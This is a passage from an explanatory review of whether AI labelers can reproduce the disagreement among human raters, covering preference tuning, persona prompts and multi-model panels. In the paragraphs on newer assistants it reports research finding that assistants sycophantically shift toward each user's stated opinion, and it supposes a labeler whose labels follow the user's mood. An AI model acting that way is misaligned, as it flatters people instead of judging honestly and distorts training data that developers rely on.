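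Extreme starting points were common in practice. When the researchers had Llama-2-7B, a small open model, write two responses to each prompt, one was often far more probable than the other under that model, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be part of the reason, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of each word or word fragment, so it shrinks as the response gets longer. The 50/50 start is therefore unrealistic for two particular texts, but it makes more sense for two families of answers, such as all those that put the parent first and all those that put the user first, provided that the answers within each family get similar scores.

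The formula also describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Developers can reduce the distortion by stopping earlier, as Xiao and colleagues accept, but they can't remove it this way because training still moves the model toward the same end point.

Their remedy is to replace the penalty for drifting with a reward for varied answers, chosen so that the ideal result matches the vote shares implied by the reward model. Applying this reward directly made a small model write unnatural text, so they restricted it to responses with a reasonably high probability under the starting model. In the best results they highlight, their measure of mismatch fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for the other model they tested. But the Llama model's responses became less varied overall, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, so a closer match on pairs of responses evidently doesn't guarantee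 more variety.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training several reward models instead of one, so that the share of reward models that prefer an answer matches the share of raters who do. On item C, three of five reward models would favour the first answer and two the second. The developer would then train a separate assistant on each reward model. Even if every assistant gave the answer its reward model favoured 98% of the time, picking an assistant at random for each request would produce a split of about 60/40.

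The method needs the share of raters on each side, but not a record of who cast each vote. Halpern and colleagues report that their sets of reward models matched rater shares better than the best possible single reward model. A single reward model is fairly easy to beat on their measure, which treats it as predicting a unanimous vote on every pair.

### Opinion surveys before and after tuning

Surveys provide a more direct test of whether tuned models give narrower opinions. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and read the probability it assigns to each answer letter, much as Bai and colleagues did to compute soft labels. They can then compare these probabilities with real people's answers.

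In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 demographic groups. They used 1,498 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and takes the order of the answer options into account. If everyone answers "a great deal", for example, a model that answers "a fair amount" scores higher than one that answers "not at all".

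The table compares an OpenAI base model with one that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model matched liberals better than it matched conservatives, but the base model matched even liberals more closely. This is probably because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, since a shift to the left alone would not explain a worse match with liberals. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than his rating even among Democrats. When the researchers exaggerated how often each group gave its most common answers, the tuned model's answers came close to those of liberals and moderates. The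 model had apparently learned these groups' most common opinions but not how much their members disagree.

The difference between these two models cannot be attributed to tuning alone, because the developers had published only incomplete descriptions of their models. The effect also varied between developers. AI21's tuned model scored 0.804 for moderates, almost the same as its similarly named base model, which scored 0.810.

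A 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues extended the method to surveys from many countries. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that the study found tuned models concentrated their probability on a few options, while people's answers were spread out. The study covered only tuned models, so it could not show whether tuning was the cause.

Sorensen and colleagues therefore compared base and tuned models from several families on the international survey questions and a 120-question personality test, averaging the results over five prompts. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance (usually defined as the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence) between the models' answers and people's. Lower values mean a closer match.

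| Model family | US survey answers: base | US survey answers: tuned | Personality test: base | Personality test: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.38 | 0.41 and 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.32 and 0.48 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

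(LLaMA has two tuned versions, Alpaca and Tulu.)

Tuning moved the models away from people's answers in every case except GPT-3 on the personality test. The researchers advise caution about the GPT-3 results because they could not confirm that the version OpenAI offered was a base model. The tuned models also went through different kinds of fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference labels.

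The base models' answers were not close to people's either. On the same scale, the answers of people in the United States and Japan were only 0.26 apart, and every base model's answers were further than that from the Americans'.

### Even answers with little behind them

A model can appear to represent divided opinion by giving every option the same probability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that base models come close to doing this. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models and compared the results with answers from about 3.2 million people.

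People's answers vary much more on some of these questions than on others. The population divides almost evenly by sex, for example, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each base model's answers, by contrast, had similar entropy from question to question. All the models also tended to favour or avoid the option labeled "A", whatever it stood for. After the researchers repeatedly shuffled the options and averaged the results to remove this bias, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options on every question.

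The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, so they evidently depended more on the content. But after averaging, their answers were generally more evenly spread than people's, and every model was closer to a uniform distribution than to the census. GPT-4 matched people most closely, but it was closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions.

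These results cast doubt on some of the findings about which groups models represent. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that these groups' survey answers are the most evenly spread, so a model that answered at random would also match them best.

Distance measures can give good scores to such uninformative answers, as they did with randomly flipped labels. On items A, B and C, a model that always answered 50/50 would be off by an average of 20 percentage points. A model sharpened with β = 0.1 from an even start would be off by about 25 points, because it is far too one-sided on B and C. But the sharpened model's probabilities differ across the three items and correctly rank them by how one-sided the human vote was.

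The objection weakens the claim that base models faithfully reproduce public opinion and lose that accuracy through tuning, but it gives much less support to the claim that tuned models give balanced answers. If a model always chose the option labeled A, averaging its answers over both orders of a yes-or-no question would make it look evenly divided, even though each answer was one-sided. A developer who records one verdict per pair would get the one-sided answers.

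The choice of questions also matters, because a model has no sex or health insurance and so has little to base an answer on when a census question asks about them. However, the researchers found the same link between evenly spread answers and apparent representation in the two opinion surveys used in earlier work. They also found that tuning did not consistently move models closer to or further from the census, although the largest models seemed to move closer. The evidence for narrowing is therefore stronger than the evidence that base models were more representative, and a developer could not recover a 60/40 split just by using a base model as the labeler.

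### Three ways to represent several views

A model that always gives the same answer may still represent several views if the answer discusses all of them. Sorensen and colleagues separate three kinds of pluralism:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it but no proof, or if a substantial share of people would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
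- Steerable pluralism means answering from a particular perspective on request.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

On item C, an Overton-pluralistic assistant would explain both the duty to the father and the user's right to a life of their own. A steerable one could argue for either side when asked. A distributionally pluralistic one would favour the duty to the father in about 60 of 100 runs.

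None of the three is always desirable. Presenting every view can create a false balance. Matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and someone has to choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that ordinary language-model training encourages some distributional pluralism, because a model learns to predict texts in proportion to how often people write them. But that population is people who write on the internet, whose opinions may be split differently from those of a developer's raters.

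### More views in each answer, less variety across answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether tuning exchanges one kind of pluralism for another. They compared the base and tuned chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each model answered 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 questions that asked for advice or other open-ended answers. It answered every question five times.

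On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model. They were also more alike, with an average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of words. Length alone probably doesn't explain the greater overlap, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged only 98 words and had an overlap of 0.45.

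The researchers then had GPT-4 classify each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its answers varied less between runs. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the chat model had gained Overton pluralism but lost distributional pluralism.

For someone reading a single answer, that may well be an improvement. Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had left out anything useful from the base model's answers. In the open-ended set, base-model answers with a lot of content that the chat model had left out tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly made points that the chat model also covered. However, the helpfulness ratings came from GPT-4, which is also preference-tuned. If tuning narrows what a judge rates as helpful, the judge could undervalue the material that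 tuning removes.

An AI labeler can't benefit from this exchange in the same way, because it has to choose between the first answer and the second, and that choice can't discuss both sides of item C as an essay can. This helps to explain why the models that Radharapu and colleagues tested were often neutral when answering a question but one-sided when judging two cases. Tuning may have taught them to express disagreement when they write an answer but not when they judge between two options.

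Prompting a base model with worked examples, as Bai and colleagues did in their main version, may not entirely avoid this narrowing. When Lake and colleagues put three example questions and answers in the Llama 2 base model's prompt, its answers became longer and more alike, and its positions became more consistent across runs, without any further training. The change was smaller than in the chat model, but it suggests that some narrowing comes from imitating an assistant, however the model learns to do it.

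### Knowing about a split without reproducing it

A tuned model can have information about disagreement that its own choices don't show. For example, a model that nearly always chooses the first answer to item C may still predict that many people would choose the second. Meister and colleagues, and later Ni and colleagues, found that the answer distributions that models stated directly usually matched people's answers better than repeated samples did.

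The sharpening formula is compatible with this. Suppose about 60% of people would prefer the first answer. If raters reward accuracy, sharpening should make a model asked for that share more likely to reply "about 60%", not "about 98%". So narrowing may affect a labeler's verdicts much more than its knowledge of what people think, and a developer could lose less information about disagreement by asking the labeler what share of people would take each side.

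To describe a split well, a model also has to recognise which views are distinct. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics, each opinion worded in several ways. When asked to count the distinct opinions in a paragraph, leading models tended to count too many. This error differs from narrowing, because a model that makes it might describe a lively debate where people had only repeated one argument in different words.

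All of the comparisons above between base and tuned models use models from 2024 or earlier. Outside researchers can rarely repeat them on the leading commercial systems of 2026, because developers seldom release the base versions. Some newer results are consistent with narrowing. For instance, when Inoshita and colleagues made GPT-5.4-mini's sampling more random, its emotion labels barely moved closer to people's. But outside researchers can't tell how much of that comes from preference tuning without access to the base version.

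Newer assistants can also vary their answers to agree with each user, rather than to represent the range of human opinion. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that such an assistant's answers will look diverse across many users, even though each user hears only their own view. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's opinion and seldom changed position for good reasons.

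The study did not test labelers, but a labeler usually reads the user's messages before choosing between two answers. If it also tends to agree with the user, it might choose the answer that favours the parent when the user sounds guilty about leaving, and the one that favours the job when the user sounds excited. Its labels on family dilemmas could then split 60/40 across a dataset just because 60% of the users sounded guilty.

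## Asking one model to answer as many different people

An AI labeler that agrees with each user produces varied labels unintentionally, but a developer can also produce them deliberately with persona prompts. These tell the model to answer as a person with a particular background, such as a retired teacher in country Y. With 100 persona prompts, one model can label a preference pair 100 times for far less than 100 raters would cost. These labels restore the information lost by replacing the raters only if they divide roughly as people's labels would.

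### From a population to a pooled vote

The method has four steps:

1. Choose the population that the labels should represent. For item C, it could be adults in countries X and Y, in equal numbers.
2. Write a description of each simulated person, ideally from records of real people.
3. Put each description in front of the item and collect one label per persona.
4. Weight the labels so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population, then add them up.

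If group g makes up a share w_g of the population and a share q_g of its personas choose the first answer, the pooled share is Σ w_g q_g. Suppose countries X and Y have equal populations, and 85% of people in X and 35% in Y choose the first answer. If a developer uses 75 personas from X and 25 from Y, and the model reproduces each country's split exactly, a simple count gives the first answer 72.5% of the votes. Giving each country half the weight produces the true figure, 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.60.

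Weighting can correct the mix of personas, but not the wrong answers a model gives for them. The persona descriptions can also introduce errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, warn that current methods of generating personas with a model are improvised and systematically bias the results. For example, if a model wrote most of the personas from country Y as ambitious young professionals, the job abroad would probably gain votes.

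### Three ways to get item C wrong

Suppose men and women both split 60/40 on item C, while the two countries differ as before. The table shows what could go wrong with personas described by sex or by country.

| | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men and women:** real raters | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| Too little spread within groups | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| **Countries X and Y:** real raters | 85/15 | 35/65 | 60/40 |
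| Exaggerated gap between groups | 95/5 | 15/85 | 55/45 |
| Right total from the wrong people | 35/65 | 85/15 | 60/40 |

If the model gives every persona the most common answer in its group, 100 personas produce a false consensus. If it exaggerates the difference between the countries, the gap grows from 50 to 80 points, but the total is only five points off, about the sampling error with 100 real raters. If it swaps the countries, the total and the variance within and between countries are all still correct. A developer could discover this mistake only by comparing each country's personas with real people from that country.

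What counts as success also depends on what the developer wants to predict. With only two labels, a group's average determines its spread, but on a 1-to-5 scale, groups with the same average can have different spreads. An average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5.

Predicting one person's label is harder. Even if a developer knew both countries' exact splits on item C and always guessed the local majority's label, they would still be wrong for about a quarter of raters.

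### Simulated survey respondents

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made an early and optimistic case for simulating groups. They turned the backgrounds of thousands of real US survey respondents into short first-person descriptions, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican". They then had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, do the same tasks as the respondents.

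In one task, people and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe supporters of each party. The researchers showed 7,675 lists to 2,873 evaluators, who guessed that 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists came from people. In two further studies, backgrounds, attitudes and reported behaviour were related in much the same ways among simulated respondents as among real ones.

The guessing test shows that the lists were plausible, but not that the simulated respondents varied as much as real ones. Each list could pass as human-written even if every simulated Republican wrote nearly the same one. The comparison of attitudes and behaviour is better evidence, though it covers only US politics. Argyle and colleagues say that their results do not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual.

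### How much a description reveals

US politics is an unusually favourable subject for this method, as *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) shows. The paper used regression to measure how much of the variance in ten sets of ratings, on matters such as toxicity, politeness and irony, the raters' recorded characteristics explained. These were usually demographics, and sometimes attitudes or habits such as media use. They explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings, while similar characteristics explained 72% of the variance in votes in the 2012 US presidential election.

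Groups can differ visibly even when group membership explains only a small percentage of the variance in answers. Suppose two groups of equal size split 71/29 and 49/51 on an item, for a total of 60/40. Group membership explains only 5% of the variance, and the other 95% is between people with the same description. To reproduce this, a model given each group's description repeatedly would have to choose the first answer in 71% of runs for one group and 49% for the other. If it always gave each group's most common answer, the gap between the groups would grow from 22 points to 100.

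Hu and Collier then tested whether persona prompts helped six models predict individual ratings in four of the datasets. The prompts brought some statistically significant but generally modest improvement in each dataset. With personas, the share of variance that GPT-4's predictions explained fell on two toxicity datasets (from 56% to 53% and from 16% to 12%) and rose on irony (from 3% to 5%).

On one of the toxicity datasets, adding personas to the prompt raised the share of variance explained by Llama-2-70b's predictions from 17% to 40%. The raters' recorded characteristics accounted for only about 3% of the variance, so the personas can hardly have supplied that much information about the raters. The longer prompt probably helped the model with the task in some other way.

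Persona prompts helped most when many raters disagreed by a small amount, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. They helped less when ratings spanned the whole scale, which is closer to a conflict like item C.

Models did much better when the description of a person helped predict their answers. Hu and Collier had models answer 21 survey questions as 600 real respondents, and one of the best captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, as it does for most rating tasks, the models often captured almost none. Item C is an easier case, since country explains about a quarter of its variance.

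### Different labels, but not always better ones

A persona can change a model's label without making it more accurate. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models on seven datasets of toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance (whether a text supports or opposes something). One prompt asked how a white, liberal woman aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree would rate the toxicity of a comment. For each text, the researchers collected answers for several profiles and took the majority label.

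In extreme cases, asking a small model to answer as a person with a given profile changed more than 80% of its labels. Accuracy rose by up to eight percentage points, but the results depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. For every text, the profiles left at least one model's label unchanged.

The larger gains do not necessarily mean that the models captured the raters' perspectives. Only two of the seven datasets recorded the raters' backgrounds, so the researchers used profiles of raters from a different dataset for the other five. Any improvement on those five must come from something else, perhaps from pooling several answers. When two of the larger models used raters' real profiles to predict those raters' own labels, accuracy rose by only one to four points, as with InstructGPT's rise from 34% to 37% on sentiment.

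### Less variety within groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied how answers vary within groups in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age or disability. For each identity and question, they collected 100 written answers from people and 100 from each of four 2023 models. The questions included what people thought about immigration and whether a message was toxic. Participants placed their own answers on a five-point scale, and GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers on the same scale.

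On nearly every measure, the models' answers were less varied than those of the people they were meant to represent. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. Making GPT-4's sampling more random did not fix this, because its answers became incoherent before they varied in meaning as much as people's did.

The researchers attribute this to the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely answer. That explanation is doubtful, because a model trained only to predict text should learn to produce each continuation about as often as people write it. Preference tuning is a more plausible cause, but it may not be the only one, because a model trained on data with moralising answers removed also gave less varied answers than people.

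A model can also vary too little on a task that doesn't involve opinions, even when its average matches people's. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on verbal fluency, where people list words that begin with a given sound or letter. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but neither individual models nor combinations of them captured the full range of human performance.

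A model given a persona may also answer the way outsiders imagine a member of that group would. Wang and colleagues had people answer both as themselves and as members of groups they did not belong to. When asked what it is like to have a given identity, models answering as White, non-binary or visually impaired people usually came closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

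The researchers' explanation is that text that names an identity is often written by people who do not share it. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants.

This problem did not appear on the labeling tasks, where personas barely changed the models' answers. That is reassuring about stereotypes but discouraging for developers who hope personas will restore disagreement.

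A developer who wants varied answers, but doesn't claim that they represent anyone, has less need for demographic personas. In the same study, giving GPT-4 random personal details, such as having a cat named George, produced at least as wide a range of answers as giving it demographic identities.

### Asking about a group instead of as a member

A developer can ask a model to state how a group's votes would be distributed, instead of having it play the group's members. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic.

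The researchers took the correct figures from each group's own ratings of the comments. On average, each comment had about 55 ratings from women, 54 from men and 15 from non-binary people. Other participants estimated the same figures as the models did. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, a model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

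The researchers explain the result by dividing the average squared error into parts:

error = b² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here b is the bias, V is the variance of individual estimates, γ is the correlation between their errors, and k is the number of estimates averaged. Adding estimates shrinks only the last term. Labels from randomly chosen group members have no bias as a measure of that group's opinion, but they vary a lot. A model's estimates vary little from run to run, so most of its error is bias, and averaging more of them does little to reduce it.

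Matching three to five raters is useful to a developer who can afford only that many, but it is not a high standard, because such small panels give a poor estimate of how people's answers are split.

Amin and colleagues expect models to do better than people when a group is broad, when each item has only a few human labels, or when the available raters come from outside the group. They expect people to do better for specific, cohesive groups and for groups that rarely appear in training data.

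On the DICES conversations, all 16 models tested became less accurate as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models were more accurate about Generation Z men with no more than a high school education than about Generation Z as a whole.

The tests covered only toxicity and conversational safety. The researchers warn against assuming that the advantage extends to areas such as politics, taste or cultural values, so their results cannot show how well a model would estimate the two countries' votes on item C.

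A model can estimate each group's share fairly well without knowing which comments divide the groups. To test this, the researchers compared the estimated differences between groups with the actual differences, comment by comment. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 when people estimated their own group's views and 0.34 for the best model, a difference that was not statistically significant. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for human estimates but below 0.08 for several models.

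Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse. One model had to estimate what share of non-binary people would find a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. It reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and predicted 42%, but the actual figure was 89%. The model applied the definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's votes, much as DeepSeek-R1 did with the hate speech guidelines in the tests by Ni and colleagues.

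The study also found that tuning made models' estimates more consistent but generally more biased. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the variance between repeated estimates fell from about 0.033 in the base version to 0.001 in the tuned one, while the average bias rose from about 1 to 10 percentage points. Tuned models were still more accurate when each model gave only one estimate, because the base versions' estimates varied so much.

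### Predicting one person's label

Demographics are a poor predictor of how a particular rater will judge an item. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that training models on raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their individual ratings. Training on each rater's own past labels helped considerably more.

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, had models judge users' preferences from descriptions of the users, and found low and inconsistent agreement with the users' own judgments. When the models also gave certainty estimates, they did better than human judges on the cases with the highest estimates. A developer could use the models' judgments for those cases and send the rest to people, but the uncertain cases may well include much of the disagreement worth recovering.

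*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the description with examples of the rater's own judgments. Thirty-two trained raters made 4,200 judgments on pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, choosing one answer or "neutral". The raters then watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. For each new label, a model received up to eight of the rater's earlier judgments and predicted first whether the rater would have a preference and then, if so, which answer the rater would choose.

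The table shows how often the predictions matched the rater's own label.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Average without the rater's examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Average with them, across 64 set-ups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without them | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgments and explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The 9.9-point gain on harmlessness came from the most successful set-up. Across all set-ups, the average gains were only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness, partly because many included records of raters' clicks and reading times, which tended to lower accuracy. Some of the benefit came from using a rater's own examples, which worked better than another rater's by an average of 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness.

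However, the method did not reliably beat simply guessing each rater's most frequent label every time. Raters disagreed with the majority label on 20 to 23% of items, and on those items the method predicted the rater's exact label 36 to 37% of the time. As He and colleagues point out, always following the majority would score zero on these items. But choosing randomly among the three labels would score 33%, so the method recovered little of the disagreement that a majority vote discards.

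Raters who often disagreed with the others were also harder to predict. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because people do not always give the same label when they judge the same pair again. Raters in the study did not judge any pairs twice, so it cannot show how close the predictions came to the best possible result.

The method still depends on human raters. The researchers drew their examples from a pool of 40 judgments per rater and task, and collecting the spoken explanations took about five times as long per item as recording clicks and reading times. A developer could use the same examples to label many new pairs, but could not use the method on a dataset that doesn't record which rater gave each label.

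## Disagreement among models as a substitute

Persona prompts draw every label from one model, so all the labels share that model's blind spots. A developer could instead ask several models from different companies to label each item, and treat the split in their labels as if it were a split among human raters. This works only if the models differ from one another in roughly the way people do.

### How many raters a panel is worth

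Suppose each of n models gives labels with the same variance v, and any two models' labels have a correlation of r. The average of the panel's labels then has a variance of v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, while the average of m independent labels has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten models whose labels correlate at r = 0.6 have an effective number of 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more models barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

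| Correlation between models | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to nine models from seven families, using 1,000 ChaosNLI items from each of three sources. It counts any departure from the human majority label as an error and measures how strongly the models' errors correlate. On the MNLI items the average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. The figures for the other two sources were 2.4 and 2.5. Human votes are not fully independent by this measure either, because people also tend to depart from the majority on the same difficult items, but they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

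Using different prompts with the same models adds less than using different models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested AI judges on product data for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge set-ups were together worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel was more accurate than any single judge.

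A panel of models with a low correlation can still be unrepresentative. If an unlimited number of models each chose the first answer to item C 90% of the time, independently of one another, each model would count as another full rater in the formula. But the panel's split would settle at 90/10, while people split 60/40. The panel's squared error would be 0.3², or 0.09. A panel of m randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 0.24/m, so the unlimited panel would be only about as accurate as 2.7 people.

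Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, made this kind of comparison with real models, using labels from 32 models on three sets of ChaosNLI items. They calculated how many randomly chosen human raters would come as close to the full human vote shares as the models did. The answer was 2.3 to 3.75, depending on the set. They estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise those figures only to 2.4 and 4.0.

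A developer can improve a small panel by choosing models that differ from one another. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. Their measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25–56%, accuracy rose slightly, and the panel's vote shares moved closer to people's in every case. The models they removed were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated the others, while the replacements ranked 15th or lower in accuracy. However, they needed human labels to choose the swaps.

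### Texts that divide both models and people

A panel of models may show which items divide people even if it poorly estimates how they split. The most favorable evidence comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which repeats classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text uses moral rhetoric. Three doctoral students, who also wrote the paper, and 13 models labeled the same 100 texts from each study, using the same instructions.

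The researchers measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that chose a given label. This is twice the variance, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. It averaged about 0.08 on texts where the three students agreed and about 0.25 on texts where they did not. If the models split by the same ratio on every text in a group, those averages would mean splits of about 96/4 and 85/15.

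Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. In total, 165 workers labeled the ten texts in each study that divided the models most and the ten that divided them least. Disagreement among the workers was 0.14 higher on the first group.

Much of the disagreement seems to have come from unclear instructions. For one study, the researchers added clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Chance-corrected agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the students. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer and more complex.

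The paper therefore makes a good case for using several models to find texts that people should check. It is weaker evidence that models can represent a population. The three students had similar training, and three is a very small panel. The tasks also involved judging whether a text fitted a definition, which makes them more like item B than item C.

Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, are less optimistic. They gave models the instructions given to human raters for natural language inference and treated each response as a separate participant's. To get varied responses, they changed the models' sampling settings, used models of different sizes from one family, or pooled different models. Pools of models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but they also had their own judgments and patterns of disagreement.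 The researchers conclude that models should not simply replace raters when a dataset must represent real differences in human judgment.

Like randomly flipped labels, a panel of models can match people overall but still disagree on the wrong items. The spread of its answers can also differ from people's even when the typical answer is similar. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The distributions differed significantly on 23 of the questions, though the gap was very large on only four. Even when models' typical answers were within the human range, their answers often varied more or less than people's.

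### Shared errors and similar answers

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, which had more options and 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

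Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Upgrading a panel to the strongest available models could therefore make their errors less independent. These comparisons don't show that people would share fewer errors, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead people too.

Majority voting offers little protection against shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a developer without the answer key could not have known which one to trust.

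Models also tend to write similar answers when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1. For each pair of models, answers to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers from the whole collection.

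That comparison exaggerates the effect, because answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, their similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 20–32% of cases. The pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. But without human answers to the same requests, it is unclear whether people's answers would have been more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues did find that ideas were strongly concentrated in their own test, where 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time and 80.5% of the metaphors compared it to a river.

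The test of scores in *Artificial Hivemind* is more relevant to AI labelers, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not re-examine it. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores followed the average human rating less closely on answers that divided people and on answers that people considered about equally good.

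Part of that drop may be statistical. Answers that raters disagree about often have average ratings near the middle of the scale, and answers with similar averages are harder for any judge to rank. The result is a good reason to distrust a judge's ranking of such answers, but it can't show whether disagreement among judges would have identified them, because the researchers compared each judge's scores with average ratings.

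### Finding gaps in written principles

Disagreement among models can also be useful even if the models don't represent people. If several models read the same principles and reach different verdicts, the principles may be contradictory or unclear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave.

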